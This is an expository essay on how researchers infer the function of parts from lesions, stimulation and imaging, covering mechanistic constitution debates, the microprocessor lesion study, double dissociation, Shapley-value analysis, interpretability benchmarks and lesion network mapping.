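The heart largely fails condition 3, because starting to read makes little difference to what it does. Blood flow in the brain meets condition 3, because it rises when people perform a mental task, but it fails condition 2. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes a passage in which Craver excludes blood flow from the mechanism because people could still do the task if someone prevented the rise. In Craver's account, a part that fails both conditions is irrelevant, and the status of a part that fails only one remains open.

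Experimenters test condition 2 by silencing or stimulating a part, and condition 3 by activating the whole system while recording from the part. Ablation only silences the part, so on its own it covers half of the test for condition 2 and none of the test for condition 3.

### The objection that part and whole change together

Craver borrowed his idea of an experimental change from the philosopher James Woodward. Woodward says that testing whether one thing affects another requires an ideal intervention, which changes the supposed cause without changing the supposed effect by some other route. To test whether barometers cause storms, someone should move the needle by hand. Lowering the air pressure would not test this, because it would change both the needle and the weather.

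Critics, including Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini, argued that condition 3 can never meet this standard. ALML's firing is part of the worm's backing up, so a change to the backing up can't happen first and then spread to its parts. Philosophers call any intervention on the whole "fat-handed" because it alters several relevant things at once. The philosopher David Lewis had made the underlying point about causes in general when he remarked that saying a whole sentence does not cause one to say its first half.

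The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the objection that condition 1 assumes we already know what is inside the mechanism. A mechanism's boundaries depend on which parts are relevant, and the test was supposed to establish that relevance.

### Causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues repair the account by treating the phenomenon as a process with an input and an output. For the worm, the input is a tap on the head and the output is backward movement. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between them, so that the input affects the part and the part helps to produce the output. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed a similar idea. Three experiments then provide the evidence, and none of them requires a whole to act on its own parts:

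1. Tap the head while silencing the neuron, and find that the worm no longer backs up normally.
2. Stimulate the neuron without a tap, and find that the worm backs up.
3. Tap the head and record from the neuron, and find that it fires as the worm backs up.

Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires experimenters to produce or prevent the same kind of activity that they record, in an overlapping range. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when a hair brushes the worm's head, and the worm also turns when an experimenter drives the neuron with a steady 80 pulses per second. Describing the neuron as "activated" in both cases would use a filler term that hides the difference in how it fired. The same caution applies to artificial networks, where setting a neuron's output to zero may give it a value it never takes on ordinary text.

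A part that passes these tests belongs to the mechanism, but a part can fail them and still belong. One kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing the other may have no visible effect. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. The bicycle is useless without the bracket, but stimulating the bracket can't drive the bicycle forward, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket. The tests don't easily distinguish the bracket, which is part of the mechanism of cycling, from the heart in the reading example, which isn't part of the mechanism of reading.

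Baumgartner and Casini object that the repaired account gives up too much. The phenomenon is the relation between taps and movements. A tap on the head changes only the input to the worm's behaviour, and changing the relation itself would mean rewiring the worm. They argue that the account is left with ordinary causal explanation, not a special relation between parts and wholes. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* similarly concludes that the repair removes the incoherence by reducing constitution to causal mediation.

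That complaint matters more to someone who wants a theory of how parts make up wholes than to an experimenter, who can learn that ALML lies between touch and movement whatever philosophers call the relation. Baumgartner and Casini's other complaint matters more in practice. The repaired account gives no grounds for calling a part irrelevant when it fails the tests, and experimenters who remove parts one at a time often find no effect.

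### Two devices that do the same job

A part can pass all of these tests while its function remains unknown. For example, suppose two devices each have two inputs and one output, which is on when exactly one input is on and off otherwise. Both devices have three parts: A and B receive the inputs, and C combines their signals to set the output.

- In Device 1, A is on when at least one input is on, and B is on when both are. C is on when A is on and B is off.
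- In Device 2, A is on when only the first input is on, and B is on when only the second is. C is on when A or B is on.

An experimenter silences parts by keeping them switched off, and tests each device on all four input combinations. The table lists the outputs with neither input on, only the first on, only the second on, and both on, in that order.

| Parts silenced | Device 1 output | Device 1 correct | Device 2 output | Device 2 correct |
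|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | off, on, on, off | 4 of 4 | off, on, on, off | 4 of 4 |
| A | off, off, off, off | 2 of 4 | off, off, on, off | 3 of 4 |
| B | off, on, on, on | 3 of 4 | off, on, off, off | 3 of 4 |
| A and B | off, off, off, off | 2 of 4 | off, off, off, off | 2 of 4 |

Suppose the experimenter's tools can only silence A and B together. Both devices then stay off whatever the inputs, which is correct in two of the four cases. She can correctly conclude that the region containing A and B is necessary, but she can't tell which device she has. If she could silence A and B separately, she could tell the devices apart immediately, because A and B perform different operations. Dividing A into smaller pieces that all did the same thing would not help.

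She also has to look at which answers are wrong, as well as how many. In Device 2, silencing A and silencing B each leave three answers right, but one lesion abolishes the response to the first input and the other abolishes the response to the second. The score alone would make the two parts look interchangeable.

Even the finest lesions fail to reveal some differences between mechanisms. If B in Device 1 is replaced with a part that is on when the two inputs are both on or both off, the new B differs from the old one only when both inputs are off. In that case A is off, which keeps C off whatever B does. The altered device therefore gives the same outputs as the original, whether both devices are intact or have the same parts silenced. An experimenter could detect the difference by turning both inputs off and recording from B.

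Part A also passes the three experiments for causal betweenness in both original devices, if the phenomenon is that turning on the first input alone turns on the output. If the experimenter silences A, the output stays off. If she stimulates A with both inputs off, the output comes on. If she turns on the first input, both A and the output come on. A is part of the mechanism in both devices, but it detects that at least one input is on in Device 1 and that only the first is on in Device 2.

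### From radios to a microprocessor

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in a 2002 essay whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells the argument in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram. A biologist would get a hundred radios, snip one transistor out of each and perhaps find a statistically significant increase in buzzing. She would conclude that the transistor is necessary for normal sound. More experiments of this kind would give her a box-and-arrow diagram, but nobody could build a radio from it.

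Brown adds a story about neuroscientists who find a computer. One of them collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, selects the few with faulty displays and discovers that the damage overlaps at the video card. Her conclusion that the display needs the video card is true and would help someone repair computers, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the experiment. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip of the kind used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed how its transistors connect, in enough detail for a simulation to run the original games. The reconstruction included 3,510 transistors of the type that Jonas and Kording later tested.

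For the chip's "behaviours" they used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They then started each game and checked whether the system got far enough to draw the first frame. They reported these results:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
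| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, which is too small a difference to matter. Roughly 45% of the transistors seemed unnecessary, and almost as many seemed necessary for all three games. The 186 whose removal stopped only one game look the most informative. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor that the chip needs for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

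Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The chip runs every game by fetching instructions from memory, decoding them and carrying them out with the same registers (small internal stores) and arithmetic unit. Its transistors contribute to simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. A transistor may stop only Donkey Kong because only that game needs a certain operation while it starts up. If so, another game that needed the same operation would fail too.

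Each result was correct, since disabling the transistor did make the game fail. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor that matters to Donkey Kong does something specific to Donkey Kong, and nobody would make that mistake about a chip whose workings are public.

Recording from the transistors did not solve the problem. Jonas and Kording found a few whose switching rate closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They knew that none of the five they presented was directly related to pixel brightness, although a neuroscientist might have said that these transistors encode it. They suggest that the transistors' activity probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

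### What would have made the lesions more informative

Jonas and Kording thought the lesions revealed little partly because of the behaviours chosen. A game uses many of the chip's operations at once, so its failure reveals little about which operation went wrong. They suggest the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. Someone could then have looked for transistors that are needed for addition but not for other operations. They note that neuroscientists find it extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, to devise a behaviour that depends on only one aspect of the brain.

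They also remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them. Cell biologists had the advantage of knowing what to look for when they located the stages of respiration.

The way they disabled the transistors also affects what the results mean, because "removing" a part always means putting something in its place, even if that is only a constant signal. Holding a part on can give the opposite impression of its importance from holding it off. Device 1 gets two cases right with A held off and three with B held off, so A seems to matter more. But it gets three right with A held on and two with B held on, which makes B seem to matter more.

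### How far the comparison with a brain goes

Jonas and Kording themselves advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, because the two differ in several ways. Brains are analogue and much slower than this chip, and they do far more in parallel. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip over a few years.

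They add that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made the chip easier to analyse. It has a clearer structure, a single type of transistor and no randomness, and they could manipulate any part of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on a brain.

This reply is less convincing on specialisation. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and the differences between its games lie in their programs, so a search for the part that handles Donkey Kong was bound to fail. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. A brain region that matters for only one of three tasks may therefore be specialised for it, even though the same inference fails for a transistor.

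One might also object that single transistors are too small a unit to remove, because neurologists usually study damage to whole regions. Jonas and Kording concede that removing a larger piece, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly separate one function from another. But they say that localising a function at any scale is only the earliest step towards understanding.

Their measure was also crude. It recorded only whether a game drew its first frame, so a transistor that the game first needed a minute later would count as having no effect. Some of the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors may be necessary for playing.

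The study is therefore weak evidence about how specialised the parts of a brain are. It is much stronger evidence that researchers can disable every component of a system, get every result right, and still not learn what the components do.

### Double dissociation

If damage to a brain region impairs one task and spares another, the region may do something specific to the impaired task, or the damage may have caused a general weakness that shows up only in the harder task. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to another region does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

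The usual conclusion is that the two functions are at least partly independent and that each depends on its own region. A common but disputed view is that this conclusion is valid only if the mind consists of modules, which are subsystems that work largely on their own.

Inferring specialisation from a double dissociation can fail, as it does in the microprocessor. If removing one transistor stops only one game and removing another stops only a different game, the pair meets the definition of a double dissociation, but neither transistor is specialised for a game.

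Device 1 also contains a double dissociation, between responding to a single input and staying off when both inputs are on. Silencing A ruins the first task and spares the second, while silencing B does the reverse. Yet the two parts work together. A comes on when either or both inputs are on, and B is needed only to cancel A's signal when both are on. An experimenter might wrongly conclude from the dissociation that A detects single inputs and B independently handles pairs.

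Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested such inferences on a larger scale. They simulated damage to a network based on the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Damage in one place reduced activity elsewhere in the network. When they applied the conventional types of inference from lesions to function, including double dissociation, every type readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

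The simulation shows that a double dissociation doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, even when the lesions are perfectly clean and there is no recovery afterwards. This result depends on how the simulation spreads activity, and it doesn't show how often neurologists' conclusions about patients are wrong.

Young and colleagues also studied a simple network that reproduces how an animal turns towards things. They developed a more formal way to reason about it, which requires knowledge of the connections but does not rely on that knowledge alone. This let them use lesions to get detailed, reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions.

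### When a second lesion repairs the first

The network that Young and colleagues studied could also reproduce a strange finding from animals, in which further damage restores a lost ability. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) describe the best-known case, the Sprague effect, in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and a later lesion of the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, can partly restore it. Young and Scannell point out in *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* that such results contradict the accepted logic of lesion studies, including its "gold standard", double dissociation.

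Device 1 behaves the same way. When both inputs are on, silencing B makes the device wrongly turn on, but silencing A as well makes it correctly stay off. So B is needed to keep the device off only while A is working. Someone who had silenced only B would miss this condition and conclude that the device needs B whenever both inputs are on.

Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, researchers can identify the true contributions of brain regions only by examining every combination of damaged and intact regions. They combine the results with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine adding the parts back one at a time to a system that has none of them, and noting how much each part improves performance when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

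Shapley value of part i = (1 / n!) × Σ [performance with i added − performance just before]

Here n is the number of parts, n! is the number of orders in which they can be restored, and the sum runs over those orders. With A and B both silenced, Device 1 gets two cases right. Restoring A first raises the number to three, and restoring B then raises it to four. Restoring B first leaves the number at two, and restoring A then raises it to four. A's value is therefore (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, and B's is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. In Device 2, each part has a value of 1.

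These values account for how the parts interact, which lesions of single parts cannot do, but they still measure only how much each part contributes. The altered version of Device 1, in which B does something different, has the same values as the original.

The method also needs a lot of data, because n parts can be damaged or intact in 2ⁿ combinations. Eight brain regions have 256 combinations, but Zavaglia and colleagues had only 148 stroke patients, so they trained a statistical model to predict the missing results. The microprocessor's 3,510 transistors have 2³⁵¹⁰ combinations, a number with more than a thousand digits.

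### A small network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single lesions with combined ones in a small artificial network that played Space Invaders. They found the network using an evolutionary algorithm. It received 12 numbers describing two frames of the game and chose among six actions. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

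They first silenced the neurons one at a time. Removing either of two input neurons did serious harm, but removing most of the others, including one labelled neuron 0, did almost none. They then cut the connections one at a time, and the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself.

This is surprising because removing neuron 0 also removes that connection and the neuron's ten others. The network's connections were fixed, so it could not have adapted to the loss. Fakhar and Hilgetag later traced the most critical contributions to connections by which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other. A likely explanation is that a neuron without its self-inhibition sends harmful signals to the rest of the network, whereas a silenced neuron sends none. Similarly, B in Device 1 prevents harm that A would otherwise do.

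Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values by sampling 1,000 of the possible orders. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential in the network. Single lesions had suggested that the network would play better without either of two neurons, while the Shapley values identified a different neuron as a hindrance.

Combined lesions corrected a serious mistake about which parts matter. To find out why neuron 0 mattered, Fakhar and Hilgetag still had to examine the network's connections and their effects.

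### Transformers with known algorithms

A game-playing network of this size is very different from a language model, and nobody wrote down its algorithm in advance. Researchers have since built transformers whose algorithms they know. A compiler called Tracr translates a short human-written program directly into a transformer's weights, so its users know which component carries out each step. Compiled weights differ from those that training normally produces. To get weights closer to normally trained ones, InterpBench trains a collection of small transformers while constraining which components in each carry out a known algorithm.

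When a model's mechanism is already known, researchers can test a localisation method directly. They run the method and count how many of the true components and connections it finds and how many irrelevant ones it includes. Nobody can do this for an ordinary language model, so researchers usually check whether the selected parts reproduce the model's behaviour instead.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, separately tests whether a method can find the circuit for a task and whether it can find where a model represents a particular intermediate quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition. Testing these separately is useful because a method could find circuits well without identifying what any part of them represents. Given the two devices, for example, a method that selected A, B, C and the connections between them would get full marks for both circuits, even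 though it gave the same answer for two different algorithms.

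## Brain lesions and imaging when regions serve many functions

Researchers localise functions in the human brain mostly by studying patients with brain damage and by scanning people as they perform tasks, but neither method directly measures what a region does.

### What lesions and scans measure

A lesion study relates where people's brains are damaged to what they can no longer do. If people with damage to one region do badly at a task and people with damage elsewhere do well, neurologists usually conclude that the task requires that region. In an fMRI study, researchers compare the blood-oxygen signal during a task with the signal during a control task. They call a region active if the difference there is larger than chance would explain.

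A region can be active during a task that doesn't need it. Rabbits learn to blink at a tone if a puff of air to the eye reliably follows it. As they learn, cells in the hippocampus fire in a pattern that closely matches the coming blink. Yet rabbits without a hippocampus learn just as well, provided the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in human vision. Researchers can work out what kind of object someone is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will classify it.

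A task can also need a region that doesn't show up in the scan, because the control task uses the region just as much.

Lesions are ambiguous for a different reason, which is that damage in one place changes activity in others, as in Young and colleagues' simulation. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, researchers silenced monkeys' left motor cortex and then recorded from 293 neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Activity changed in both hemispheres. Some neurons stopped firing during movements, and others that had shown little activity began to fire in large bursts. An animal's clumsiness after an injury to the motor cortex may therefore come partly from physically intact regions.

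### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists call inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region reverse inference. For example, if a scan shows that Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, is active while people listen to music, a researcher might infer that the listeners are using language to follow the tune. Weiskopf, in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, cites the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's warning that the less selective the region is, the weaker the inference. If many processes activate a region, its activity is weak evidence for any one of them.

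Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of the process, given activity = prior odds × (chance of activity with the process ÷ chance of activity without it)

Poldrack estimated these chances for Broca's area in 2006, from a database of published scans. The area was active in 19% of comparisons that involved language (166 of 869) and 8.5% of those that did not (199 of 2,353), so activity was about 2.3 times as likely when language was involved. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language should therefore raise that to 69% on seeing Broca's area active. Someone who started at 10%, as one might for listening to music, should raise it only to about 20%.

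These figures depend on which tasks researchers have chosen to study and how they labelled those tasks. Still, they show that reverse inference is a matter of degree. Activity in Broca's area is some evidence of language processing, but much weaker evidence than the region's reputation suggests.

### Pluripotency, degeneracy and the problem of grain

Reverse inference is weak when a region is pluripotent, meaning it serves several functions. *The embodied brain* (Matyja and Dolega, 2015) pairs pluripotency with degeneracy, in which different regions can perform the same function, as when one region takes over after another is damaged.

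The claim "region R does F" can mean that R does F whenever it is active, which is false if R also serves other functions (pluripotency). It can also mean that the brain always uses R to do F, which is false if the brain can do F without R (degeneracy).

Researchers can often correct a claim that ties a region to a single function by describing the function or the region more broadly, but the new claim may be less informative. "Broca's area produces speech" is false as a full account if the area also helps people to follow music or recognise actions. "Broca's area handles sequences" might be true of all these tasks, but it rules out very little, because nearly every task involves a sequence and other regions handle sequences too. Enlarging the region causes a similar problem. "The left hemisphere produces speech" is true of most people, but the hemisphere includes so much tissue that the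 claim hardly constrains how they produce speech.

Researchers could instead try to divide the region into parts that each have a single function. This sometimes helps, but de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, report that regions still serve several functions whether researchers divide the brain into ten regions or a thousand. Even some single neurons in *C. elegans* take part in either sensing or movement, depending on what the worm and its other neurons are doing.

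### Evidence for neural reuse

Michael Anderson's massive redeployment hypothesis gives a reason to expect pluripotency. As *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) explains, Anderson argues that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution should tend to reuse existing circuits instead of adding new ones. A typical region should then serve many kinds of task. Recently evolved functions, such as language, should draw on more widely scattered regions than older functions do, because more circuits were available for them to use.

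Weiskopf collects the main figures on brain regions that serve many functions, from Anderson's analyses and others. Some come from positron emission tomography (PET), an older scanning method that uses a radioactive tracer. Brodmann areas are numbered divisions of the cortex that differ in how their cells are arranged.

| Data analysed | Finding |
|---|---|
| 35 PET studies | A task activated 3.3 Brodmann areas on average, and each area was active in 3.4 tasks |
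| 135 tasks in attention, perception, imagery and language | A task activated 5.97 areas on average, and 93% of left-hemisphere regions also served a task of another category |
| 1,138 tasks in 11 domains, over 78 regions | The average diversity score was 0.70 |
| 1,127 tasks | Networks for different domains shared more regions, and fewer connections, than chance would predict |

The diversity score runs from 0, for a region active in only one domain, to 1, for a region equally active in all of them. An average of 0.70 is hard to reconcile with the idea that each region serves only one domain, such as language, attention or memory.

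The figures are much weaker evidence against the idea that each region performs one operation. A language task and an attention task may both require people to look at a screen, remember an instruction and choose a response. A region that only held instructions in mind would be active in both and score as highly diverse. The scans also measure activity, so some of these regions may be active in tasks that don't need them.

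Other experiments address the second problem. De Wit and Matheson describe a study in which sighted people wore blindfolds and trained intensively in braille for five days. Researchers then disrupted their visual cortex with magnetic pulses (transcranial magnetic stimulation), and this interfered with their sense of touch. The visual cortex had come to play a causal part in a task that involved no vision. Learning to read also seems to repurpose brain tissue. Ptak and colleagues report that people who can't read respond to faces about equally on both sides of the brain, whereas in readers, responses to words have spread into the face-sensitive areas on the left.

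Some evidence also supports degeneracy. When native speakers of Chinese and English did the same simple sums equally well, one group relied more on areas near the language regions and the other on visual and premotor areas. However, the groups may have used different methods. If one recited number facts and the other pictured an abacus, they did the same task using different operations, and each operation might still have had its own location.

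### Replies to the problem, tried on Broca's area

Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed several ways to preserve some form of localisation. Broca's area is a good test of these proposals because the original evidence for locating speech there seemed secure. Paul Broca's patient had damage in this region and had lost nearly all his speech, but he could still understand other people. Later evidence showed, however, that small injuries confined to Broca's area usually cause only a temporary loss of speech, and scans show activity there during many tasks that involve no speaking.

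Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that when a region appears to do many things, researchers should look for a single, more abstract operation that it performs in all of them. For Broca's area, a popular candidate is building hierarchies out of sequences, such as phrases out of words or actions out of movements. This hypothesis is testable if it makes predictions that could fail. For instance, activity should rise when researchers nest a sequence of tones more deeply without making it longer or harder to remember, and should not rise for a difficult task with no hierarchical structure. But if researchers widen the description whenever another task activates the area, no result can count against it.

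Daniel Burnston proposed contextualism, the view that a region's function varies with context, so researchers should state what it does under particular conditions. De Wit and Matheson hold a strong version of this view. They cite an experiment in which people watched videos in a scanner while looking for either humans or vehicles. Switching targets changed what almost every region of the cortex responded to. Under contextualism, Broca's area could help order words when someone is speaking and help interpret gestures when she is watching someone else's hands. But a list of contexts, each with its own function, only restates the data. To go further, a contextualist has to identify what in the context changes the function and use this to predict what the area will do in an untested context.

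Colin Klein suggests that one such factor is which other regions are active at the same time. On this view, researchers should localise functions to networks, and Broca's area can contribute to language in one network and to action in another. Matyja and Dolega defend this as a looser kind of localisation that is fully compatible with pluripotency. Anderson's analyses fit it well, since different domains shared regions more than they shared connections. But assigning language to a network does not explain what Broca's area contributes to it. Weiskopf adds that, in an extreme case, two functions could share nearly all their regions and differ only in how those regions interact, so listing the regions would not distinguish them.

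Joseph McCaffrey argued in 2015 that none of these strategies suits every region, because regions serve multiple functions in different ways, as organs do. Some regions may perform one operation that many tasks need, and others may perform several unrelated operations. Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, likewise expect more specialised circuits for early sensory processing and rapid automatic reactions than for complex thought.

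A study of Broca's area supports McCaffrey. In 2012 Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher mapped the area separately in each person they scanned, since averaging across people blurs small differences in position. They found parts that responded strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or memory tasks. Neighbouring parts responded to many kinds of tasks, and more strongly as the tasks got harder. A single abstract operation for the whole of Broca's area would therefore have to describe two different kinds of tissue. The language parts look like good candidates for traditional localisation, while one of the other strategies looks better suited to the parts beside them.

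Weiskopf's own, more radical suggestion is that psychological and neural models may divide the same system differently and both be right. He counts a component as real if changing it has large, specific and predictable effects. For example, a psychologist might find that rarer words slow people's choice of words, while more deeply nested clauses slow their grasp of grammar. That would be evidence for two components even if both depended on the same part of Broca's area and no local injury could affect one without the other. Ptak and colleagues similarly argue that the main achievement of lesion studies has been to separate mental operations rather than to find specialised brain areas.

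This conflicts with Poldrack's proposal that psychologists should reconsider the distinction between two supposed mental processes if scans can't tell them apart. Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and others tried this on processes that control attention and action. Scans distinguished most of them fairly well, but didn't distinguish switching between tasks from selecting a response. Weiskopf is right that this is weak grounds for abandoning the distinction, because two processes could use the same regions in different ways. But if both models are correct and neither maps onto the other, as his pluralism allows, someone still has to explain how changes in neurons produce the effects that the psychological model predicts.

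### Localisation as a productive error

The best case for localising functions holds even if the first attempt is wrong. Bechtel and Richardson argue that a wrong localisation often leads researchers to the decomposition that corrects it, because a definite claim about where a function happens gives them something to test.

In the 1870s the neurologist David Ferrier removed the angular gyrus, a region near the back of the brain, from monkeys. The monkeys then seemed blind, so he concluded that vision was located there. Munk's rival claim that vision was located in the occipital lobe led to more careful surgery. Ferrier had probably cut the nerve fibres that run beneath the angular gyrus to the occipital lobe.

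Munk was right about the location, but Hubel and Wiesel's work on edges raised the narrower question of how the brain gets from edges to objects. Researchers who looked further forward in the brain found cells that respond to faces. Hu and colleagues recount that some researchers first took these cells to be the answer, as though each cell stood for one object, but the question changed again when evidence showed that many cells carry the information jointly. Later experiments found that silencing or stimulating face-selective regions altered how animals and people perceived faces. This showed that the regions mattered to face perception, but not what they computed.

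Le Chang and Doris Tsao came much closer in 2017. They described each of a large set of faces by 50 numbers, half for its shape and half for its surface appearance, and showed the faces to monkeys while recording from about 200 face cells. The firing rate of a typical cell followed a weighted sum of the 50 numbers:

firing rate ≈ baseline + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

Very different faces can have the same weighted sum, and the cell fired equally to faces that did. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at from the cells' combined activity. The formula predicts how a cell will respond to a face the monkey has never seen, which can't be predicted just from knowing that the region processes faces. But Chang and Tsao could hardly have found the formula without knowing where to put their electrodes.

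Noble and colleagues give a reason not to count on researchers correcting errors this way. Conventional methods of analysing scans test each small piece of the brain separately, so they detect only the strongest parts of a widespread signal. Other researchers then choose those places for their next studies and analyse them with the same methods. Ferrier's mistake came to light because somebody operated elsewhere and got a different result. A localisation is productive only if researchers then do experiments that could overturn it.

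### When the kind of damage changes the conclusion

Male zebra finches learn a courtship song and then sing it almost identically for life. A brain region called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the song more directly. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced Nif with a drug, which immediately disrupted the song. But when they destroyed Nif permanently, the birds were singing normally again within days. This recovery weakens the evidence from the drug experiment that Nif helps to produce the song.

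Otchy and colleagues explained the difference by recording from HVC. Silencing Nif abruptly removed HVC's usual input and disturbed HVC's activity. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC's activity and the song returned to normal over the same days. So silencing Nif had disrupted the song by temporarily disturbing HVC, and the song itself did not depend on Nif. They saw the same contrast in rats, whose practised movements broke down when the motor cortex was silenced but recovered after it was permanently damaged. A more recent experiment in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* fits this account, because brief pulses of light that perturbed Nif's connections to HVC during singing had no measurable effect on the song in four birds.

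But recovery doesn't always mean that the damaged part was unnecessary. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The birds' song stayed badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to its original form, although some HVC activity remained abnormal. The birds seem to have found a different way to produce the same song. If the researchers had listened only at the end, they might have concluded that the muted neurons did nothing.

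Temporary silencing can make a brain region look more important than it is, as in Otchy's finches, but permanent damage can make a region look less important. *Methods matter*, a guide to such techniques, gives an example from monkeys, in which the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus connect separately to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Destroying either structure impairs rapid eye movements only for a while, but destroying both impairs them permanently, so each can compensate enough to hide the loss of the other. Temporarily silencing one structure does impair the movements, because the other has had no time to compensate.

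In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues found a backup of this kind in mice and used it to learn how the parts were organised. Their mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right depending on where the object had been. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) fire in a pattern that predicts which way the mouse will lick. Each hemisphere has one ALM. Earlier work, which *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* reviews, had shown that silencing one of them during the wait biased mice towards licking on the silenced side.

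Hu and colleagues set out three possible ways for the brain to maintain the pattern: each hemisphere might do so alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. Li and colleagues used light to silence one ALM briefly during the wait. That ALM lost its pattern, but the pattern quickly returned once the light went off, and it matched the side the mouse was about to choose. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait was over, so one hemisphere had evidently been restoring it in the other. When they cut the bundle of fibres joining the hemispheres, each could still maintain the pattern by itself.

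If Li and colleagues had used only one-sided silencing, they might have concluded that ALM's activity during the wait didn't matter, or that some other region kept the plan and sent it back. They also used two-sided silencing and the cut, and together these showed that the plan is held in two partly redundant stores, each able to correct the other. They had started with specific hypotheses that predicted different results. But their experiments don't show how the neurons in either hemisphere keep a choice in memory for more than a second.

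### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Patients with the same symptom often have damage in different places. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced a method, lesion network mapping, to find out whether those places belong to a common network. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* counts more than 200 published studies and at least seven clinical trials that rely on it. The method has three steps:

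1. Mark each patient's lesion on a standard map of the brain.
2. In scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, find which regions' activity rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location. Researchers call this functional connectivity.
3. Combine the results for all the patients, and look for regions connected to most of the lesions.

Nobody scans the patients' own connections. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the whole procedure therefore reduces to adding up rows of one fixed table, C, in which each entry C(i, r) is the connectivity between regions i and r in healthy people. For patients s with lesions mₛ, each covering |mₛ| regions, the value of the map at region r is:

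map(r) = Σₛ (1/|mₛ|) Σ_{i in mₛ} C(i, r)

In a hypothetical brain, a hub, H, has a connectivity of 0.6 with each of regions A, B and C, which have a connectivity of only 0.1 with each other. One symptom follows damage to A or B. Its map, which adds up the connectivity of the damaged regions, gives H a total of 1.2 and C, the other undamaged region, 0.2. Another symptom follows damage to B or C, and its map gives H 1.2 and A 0.2. H scores highest on both maps, though neither symptom has any special connection to it. With many scattered lesions, the map approaches the sum of all the rows in the connectivity matrix, which only measures how well connected each region is.

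Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published networks for conditions as different as migraine, addiction and schizophrenia. Up to 74% of the networks included the same few regions, among them the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Seventy-eight of the 102 networks significantly resembled the map of overall connectivity. When they moved the lesions from several studies to random places, the new maps' correlations with the originals ranged from 0.73 to 0.95.

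They also found that nine basic properties of the table explained 93% of the variation in the maps. That figure alone doesn't show, as they concluded, that the maps contain no real information about particular diseases, because the nine properties include the brain's main networks and the analysis could weight them differently for each map. A map that correctly linked blindness to the visual network would also fit well. There is stronger evidence against the maps in another result: of the 78 they could compare with maps of random lesions, 70 were no different, even by a lenient standard.

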